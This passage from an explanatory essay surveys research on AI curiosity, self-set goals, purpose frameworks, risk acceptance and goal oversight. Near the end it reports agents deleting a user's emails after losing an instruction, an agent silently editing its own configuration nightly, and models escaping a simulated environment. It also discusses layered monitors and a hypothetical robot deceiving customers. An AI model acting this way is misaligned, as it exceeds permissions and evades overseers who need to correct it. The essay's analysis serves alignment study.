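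- Honesty and helpfulness might depend on some chance of getting caught, which an AI much more powerful than people would hardly face.
- The desire for a certain outcome might slowly win out over pride in good conduct, for example by shifting society's norms until they allowed the outcome.

His answer to the last worry is that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since too much would override everything else and too little would do nothing. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because sympathy may already be too strong by the time it is strong enough to matter. Human instincts also can't settle the worry about power, as they evolved among people who could usually punish one another.

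Byrnes suspects that curiosity, in the form of a strong dislike of confusion, can lead people to admire others who explain things clearly, and then to take pride in being truthful themselves. He hopes to produce the same effect in an AI, though he describes the mechanism as convoluted and is still unsure how it works. If he is right, curiosity could contribute to good character, but only in an agent that also cares what others think of it.

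Other proposals cast AI as the parent instead of the child. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's idea that training an AI resembles bringing up a child who will one day be stronger than us and look after us. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to express this mathematically, with a network that learns a caring disposition it can't later trade away for reward. On this view, developers should copy how parents choose goals for their children's sake, rather than how children choose their own goals, although Christian warns that such care could leave people spoiled and passive.

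### Settling for almost always

Perhaps people shouldn't expect perfect behaviour from AI, just as parents don't expect it from children. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning make an agent useful but also enable it to deceive and disobey. He thinks people can hope at best for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved adults and trained animals. He wants agents to learn values in stages, as children do, with each lesson suited to what the agent can already do.

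Minai is probably right that no agent will satisfy everyone, since people disagree about what is acceptable. But an AI that runs in many copies could choose acceptably "almost always" and still make many unacceptable choices every day. A person who makes 1,000 choices a day, one in 100,000 of them unacceptable, does something unacceptable about once every three months. A million copies of an agent with the same record would together do so 10,000 times a day. The consequences also depend on what the agent has access to, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

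van Lier and colleagues take account of this by asking whether the remaining harm is acceptable, not just how closely the agent's values match ours. They compare the task to building a playground. Curious children have little sense of danger and some will fall, so the builder keeps the platforms low and the ground soft. It is a sensible approach for a household robot. It works less well for an agent that can find its way out of the playground, as some of the language models on the simulated island did.

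### Whether an AI needs curiosity at all

Minai also maintains that an agent without curiosity couldn't succeed in a complicated and changing world. If so, capable AIs would at least share one important motive with children. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that any capable mind has to investigate things, but argue that it doesn't have to enjoy doing so. It can calculate what the information would be worth:

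value of information = expected result with it − expected result without it − cost of getting it

For example, suppose an agent repairing a program has two possible fixes, equally likely to be right, and trying the wrong one wastes an hour. If it picks one without more information, it wastes 30 minutes on average. If reading the error log for ten minutes would show which fix is right, doing so saves 20 minutes on average. But if the same fix would work whatever the log shows, reading it wastes ten minutes, even if the log is interesting.

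A curious person sometimes finds treasure by poking at an odd patch of ground for no good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could learn from such cases that odd things are often worth a brief look, and set aside time for them. They make a similar argument about novelty. An AI that wanted only the tastiest cheesecake might spend a million years trying a new recipe each time, but once it had found the best one, it would make that one forever without getting bored.

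The two sides mean somewhat different things by curiosity. Minai argues convincingly that an agent has to explore, and Yudkowsky and Soares that exploring doesn't require a love of discovery. It is harder to say which kind of agent developers will get. Calculating the value of information can be extremely difficult, and an AI that earned rewards for exploring early in training might keep a preference for it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, but expect that such a preference wouldn't look much like human curiosity, and that a sufficiently capable AI might replace it with something more efficient.

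For an assigned task such as a code repair, an agent without curiosity could be what the user wants, since it would read only the files that might change the repair. But information has value only relative to a goal, so an agent without a goal can't find one by calculating the value of information.

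## Tying self-set goals to human purposes

An agent can't work out a final goal by calculation alone, so a person has to supply one. But if the person also specifies every step towards it, the agent has nothing left to choose. Some roboticists propose that people state what they want in general terms and leave the robot to find and practise specific goals that would help achieve it.

### The purpose framework

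Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) develop this proposal in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, which they revised in 2025. They worry that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation will learn a little about many things but not enough about what its user needs.

Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose as what a person wants a robot to learn, do or avoid, regardless of the setting. A shopkeeper's purpose might be that the robot sort her fruit into different containers. The robot needs an internal version of this purpose, which they first called a "desire" and now mostly call a "robot purpose". "Desire" is harder to confuse with the shopkeeper's purpose. A desire is a need if a designer built it in, and a mission if the robot acquired it later, for instance from the shopkeeper's instructions. A state-goal is the set of physical situations that would satisfy the purpose in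 a particular setting.

| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's purpose | Sort the fruit into different containers | The same |
| Shopkeeper's goal | Bananas in a basket, pineapples in a crate | Apples in a pot, pears on a plate |
| Robot's desire (a mission) | Its internal version of the purpose | The same |
| Robot's goal | Camera images that it classes as sorted bananas and pineapples | Camera images that it classes as sorted apples and pears |
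| State-goal | The bananas really are in the basket and the pineapples in the crate | The apples really are in the pot and the pears on the plate |

The robot gets from its desire to a goal with a function *f*, which turns what it observes into abstract terms such as "each kind of fruit has its own container":

robot's goal = { *o* : *f*(*o*) ∈ *P* }

Here *o* is an observation and *P* is the set of abstract outcomes that the desire covers. Each outcome has a utility, which is negative if the robot should avoid that outcome. Because *P* isn't specific to bananas, the same desire still applies in a shop that sells mangoes. The robot and the shopkeeper are aligned when their goals refer to the same state-goal.

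A designer might build curiosity into an agent as a need, such as a desire to learn to handle fruit, and score it by expected information gain. Curiosity is then one of the agent's several desires, and a person has chosen its subject and priority.

A purpose like this also needs a different measure of success. Sorting requires only one good arrangement, but a robot learning to handle fruit should master as many as it can, because the shopkeeper will pick among them later. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore average the robot's competence over every outcome the purpose covers. A robot that manages two arrangements 90% of the time and two others 10% of the time scores 0.5 on this average, but would score 0.9 if only its best arrangement counted.

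### Where alignment can fail

The robot may form the wrong desire if it learns its mission from a few examples, because a few examples often fit several purposes. If the shopkeeper shows it a tray of strawberries and a tray of limes, it might conclude that she wants fruit sorted by colour, and put the red apples with the strawberries.

Even with the right desire, the robot may ground it badly in a new setting. Suppose it has to sort two limes and two unripe lemons into a shop's lime and lemon baskets, but all four fruits look the same to its camera. All six ways of putting two fruits in each basket look sorted to the robot, but the shopkeeper accepts only one.

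Desires can also conflict. One way to arbitrate between them is to add them up:

total = Σ priority × utility

In one of Baldassarre and colleagues' examples, a user wants a robot to visit people during the day. This mission has a priority of 10, and the robot's need to keep its battery charged has a priority of 2. The robot neglects its battery by day, and at night it disturbs a sleeping person on its way to the charger. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives a negative utility to approaching people at night.

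Whether the lower priority helps depends on the utilities. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1 and charging an almost empty battery has a utility of 4. Charging then scores 2 × 4 = 8, which loses to a visit at priority 10 but beats one at priority 5. If charging had a utility of only 2, it would score 4, and the robot would still let its battery run flat.

Curiosity counts toward the same sum as the robot's other desires. Suppose sorting scores 5, curiosity has a priority of 2, and dropping a melon for the first time has an information utility of 3, which falls by 10% with every drop. The first three drops would score 6 (2 × 3), 5.4 and 4.86, so the robot would drop two melons before going back to sorting. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that designers could instead put some desires, such as safety, in a strict order, so that the robot has to satisfy them before it considers anything else.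 A rule of this kind against damaging the stock would prevent the robot from dropping the melons.

These are all thought experiments. They are useful because they show that designers can work on the problems one at a time, but solving those problems requires actual robots.

### From a request to a drive

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, tried to automate the translation of a user's purpose into drives for a robot. One language model questions the user about a vague request until she agrees that it has understood. A second splits the agreed purpose into missions and gives each a weight. A third writes a drive for each mission. A drive is a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. The robot still has to learn which actions reduce its drives.

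For sorting two apples by colour, the drives for putting them in place were

drive(red apple) = max(0, 0.5 − *x*(red))

drive(green apple) = max(0, *x*(green) − 0.5)

where *x* is the apple's position from left to right. A red apple at 0.2 produces a drive of 0.3, which falls to zero when the apple reaches the right half of the table. A person can read these formulas and check them, which is harder with a neural network. Checking them also reveals a gap. The formula for the red apple doesn't mention the table, so an apple that had rolled off the right-hand edge would presumably satisfy it too.

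The researchers wrote an ideal description of each of three tasks, and 45 vague requests for them, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They measured how close each request was in meaning to the ideal, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The requests initially scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the model a picture of the intended result raised the scores, but they became consistently high only after the model talked to the user. These conversations took an average of three rounds with a picture and 4.5 without one, though some without a picture took as many as 11.

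Even with conversation, the drives for stacking cylinders by size, the hardest task, were invalid in 6 of 15 cases, usually because the description was still ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that a clear description produced essentially the same drives on every run, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives. A robot could use that variation as a sign that it should ask another question before it acts.

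In the final test, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum.

The method clearly works for simple tasks when the user knows what she wants. But the researchers wrote both the vague requests and the ideal answers, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would work for shopkeepers. The similarity score is also crude, since "red on the right" and "red on the left" would probably be rated close in meaning. A conversation can only settle questions that somebody thinks to raise, so a user who never pictures an apple on the floor won't notice that the description allows it.

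### How much misalignment to accept

van Lier and colleagues, who include Duro, doubt that any such process can align a robot completely. Somebody has to choose the values, and can't consult everyone. A short list of values leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change, and the robot may not learn them properly. Since some misalignment will remain, they set three conditions for accepting the risk it brings.

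The risk has to be limited. This depends on its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether small harms add up. A robot that often bruises a pear may be tolerable, while one that very occasionally blinds someone is not. The risk also has to be justified to the people who bear it. A robot that endangers only the night cleaners could have a low average risk and still be unfair to them. Finally, people must be able to revise their judgement that a risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues mention playground equipment that once seemed safe and now burns children in hotter summers.

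They propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first test the robot and remove features that exaggerate its abilities, such as eyes that can't see. Experts then decide where it may work. Next, it learns in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several people can supervise it and stop unwanted behaviour. What it may learn there becomes an "authorized envelope", which limits what it can learn later in someone's home.

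This order is sensible because mistakes are easier to catch in a museum than in a home. But an envelope drawn up in one place may not suit another. A robot that enters any room with an open door is harmless in a museum, but in a house it could walk in on someone using the bathroom. Van Lier and colleagues allow for updates to the envelope, but they leave open who would oversee the process and whether it would work for systems based on language models. They also don't say how much risk is too much, so two panels could apply the same conditions and disagree. Their argument gives no reason to stop improving alignment, since a better-aligned robot will usually leave less risk to justify.

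### Creativity and control

Outside robotics, researchers disagree about whether developers should constrain open-ended AI this closely. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. It compares two societies trying to invent a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on, and hardly anyone discovers anything.

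Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The last two diverged in biological evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who also pursue art and justice, and who use birth control. They think that nearly everything of moral worth came from this divergence. If so, developers who hold an agent strictly to its reward might prevent something better from emerging.

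One weakness of this comparison is that the shopkeeper has wishes her robot could fail to meet, while evolution had none. A robot that outgrows its reward might end up with nobler aims than hers, or it might stop sorting fruit. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. They note that breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but also that the cane toads Australia released to control a pest devastated wildlife without affecting the pest.

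In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues argued that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds novel and learnable. Suppose an observer stops studying a system after its 100th invention. If the 150th then surprises her by 2 bits and the 300th by 5, the inventions are novel because later ones surprise her more. If studying until the 200th would have reduced her surprise at the 300th to 3 bits, they are also learnable. Television static isn't open-ended because it isn't learnable.

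Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use the same definition to argue for caution in a paper first circulated in 2025 and now titled "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents". An observer who approves a system after its 100th invention may still know little about the 300th. Even if she keeps studying the system, the 300th surprises her more than the 150th did. So a safety test before release isn't enough, and somebody has to keep testing the system afterward.

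Sheth and colleagues cite as evidence an incident with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. A user had told an agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the conversation and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. They count these agents as forerunners of open-ended AI, though losing an instruction has little to do with seeking novelty.

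Surprising behaviour also need not be harmful. A program that kept composing new kinds of melody would be open-ended and quite safe. Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment doesn't follow from the definition alone. They are less convincing when they say that speed, novelty and safety always trade off, so that improving any two makes the third worse. A faster simulator could let developers generate more designs and also test each one more thoroughly.

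The two sides are closer than the subtitle suggests, because Sheth and colleagues would allow open-ended research more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine. The two sides disagree more about whether anyone needs fully open-ended agents. If Hughes and colleagues are right, developers who want superhuman AI will have to build such agents and learn to control them. Otherwise, developers could get most of the benefits from agents that choose only their subgoals. Those subgoals are easier to judge because someone has already set the final goal.

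### Limiting, ranking and reviewing goals

A designer can apply a human standard by limiting which goals an agent may consider, by changing how it ranks them, or by having someone review its choices before it acts. Suppose the shopkeeper lets her robot choose what to practise after closing time:

| Goal | Learning progress | Value to the shop | Progress × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place pears without bruising them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
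| Juggle lemons | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Open the till | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot followed learning progress alone, it would spend the night on the till.

The shopkeeper could limit the robot to goals that involve fruit and containers. The robot then couldn't choose the till, however interesting the lock is. This also works when a harmless activity and a harmful one have the same learning curve, provided that only the harmless one is allowed.

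The limit fails when the harm depends on something the list doesn't describe. Putting peaches in the empty basket by the door is a permitted goal, but the basket might belong to a customer who is allergic to peaches, and the robot's goals have terms for fruit and baskets but not for customers. Designers may also struggle to draw the limit without crossing it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a test in which a program has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall.

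**Changing the ranking.** Under the limit, the robot still juggles lemons because it makes more progress on them than on pears. If the shopkeeper instead multiplies progress by value, the robot chooses the pears. OMNI's labels for interesting tasks and the purpose framework's utilities work this way. Human empowerment and Byrnes's social drives would also act on the ranking.

But a ranking always puts some option first, even when every option is bad. Suppose the only fruit in the shop is packed in a customer's order. Unpacking and repacking it offers progress of 0.3 and has a value of 0.2 as practice. The score is only 0.06, but the robot unpacks the order because nothing else scores higher. OMNI has the same weakness, because its penalty for boring tasks has no effect if all the tasks are boring. Giving "do nothing" a score of 0.1 would stop the robot from unpacking the order, but only if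 the other scores are about right. Sheth and colleagues warn that a model of what people find interesting may be misaligned with their values.

If a shop robot lists its self-set goals each evening, the shopkeeper can review them and cross out repacking the fruit because she knows that a customer is coming at eight. Nobody has told the robot about the customer, and no general rule about fruit would cover the visit.

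Human review fails when there are too many goals to read. Suppose the robot proposes 600 goals a night, three of them harmful, and the shopkeeper takes ten seconds to review each. Reviewing them all would take 100 minutes. If she reviews 30 at random, she has an 86% chance of missing all three harmful ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which a monitor that is cheap to run screens every goal and passes the doubtful ones to a person. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful goals and 5% of the harmless ones, the shopkeeper has about 33 to review, which takes five or six minutes. Even if she judges all of those correctly, the monitor will miss a harmful goal about once every three nights.

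She would also approve the goal without seeing how the robot plans to reach it. She might approve "clear the bench by morning" and then find that the robot had thrown the fruit in the bin.

The OpenClaw incident is a good argument for using limits where a mistake would be permanent. The instruction to ask first was a form of review, which stopped working when the agent lost the instruction. If the agent had never had permission to delete emails, the loss would have mattered much less. Rankings are better suited to ordinary preferences, such as pears over lemons, because a mistake wastes only an evening. Review is most useful for facts that only the people present know, so a designer should keep the list they review short enough to read. For an agent repairing a program, this could mean denying it the server's password, ranking steps by how much they help the repair, and having it ask the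 user before removing any tests.

These methods all depend on whose standard the designer uses. Suppose the shopkeeper wants the robot to hide bruised pears at the bottom of customers' bags. If it learns to do that, its state-goal matches hers, and by Baldassarre and colleagues' definition it is aligned with her on that purpose. Their framework can protect the customers only if the designer has built in a need to treat them honestly and ranked it above the shopkeeper's requests.
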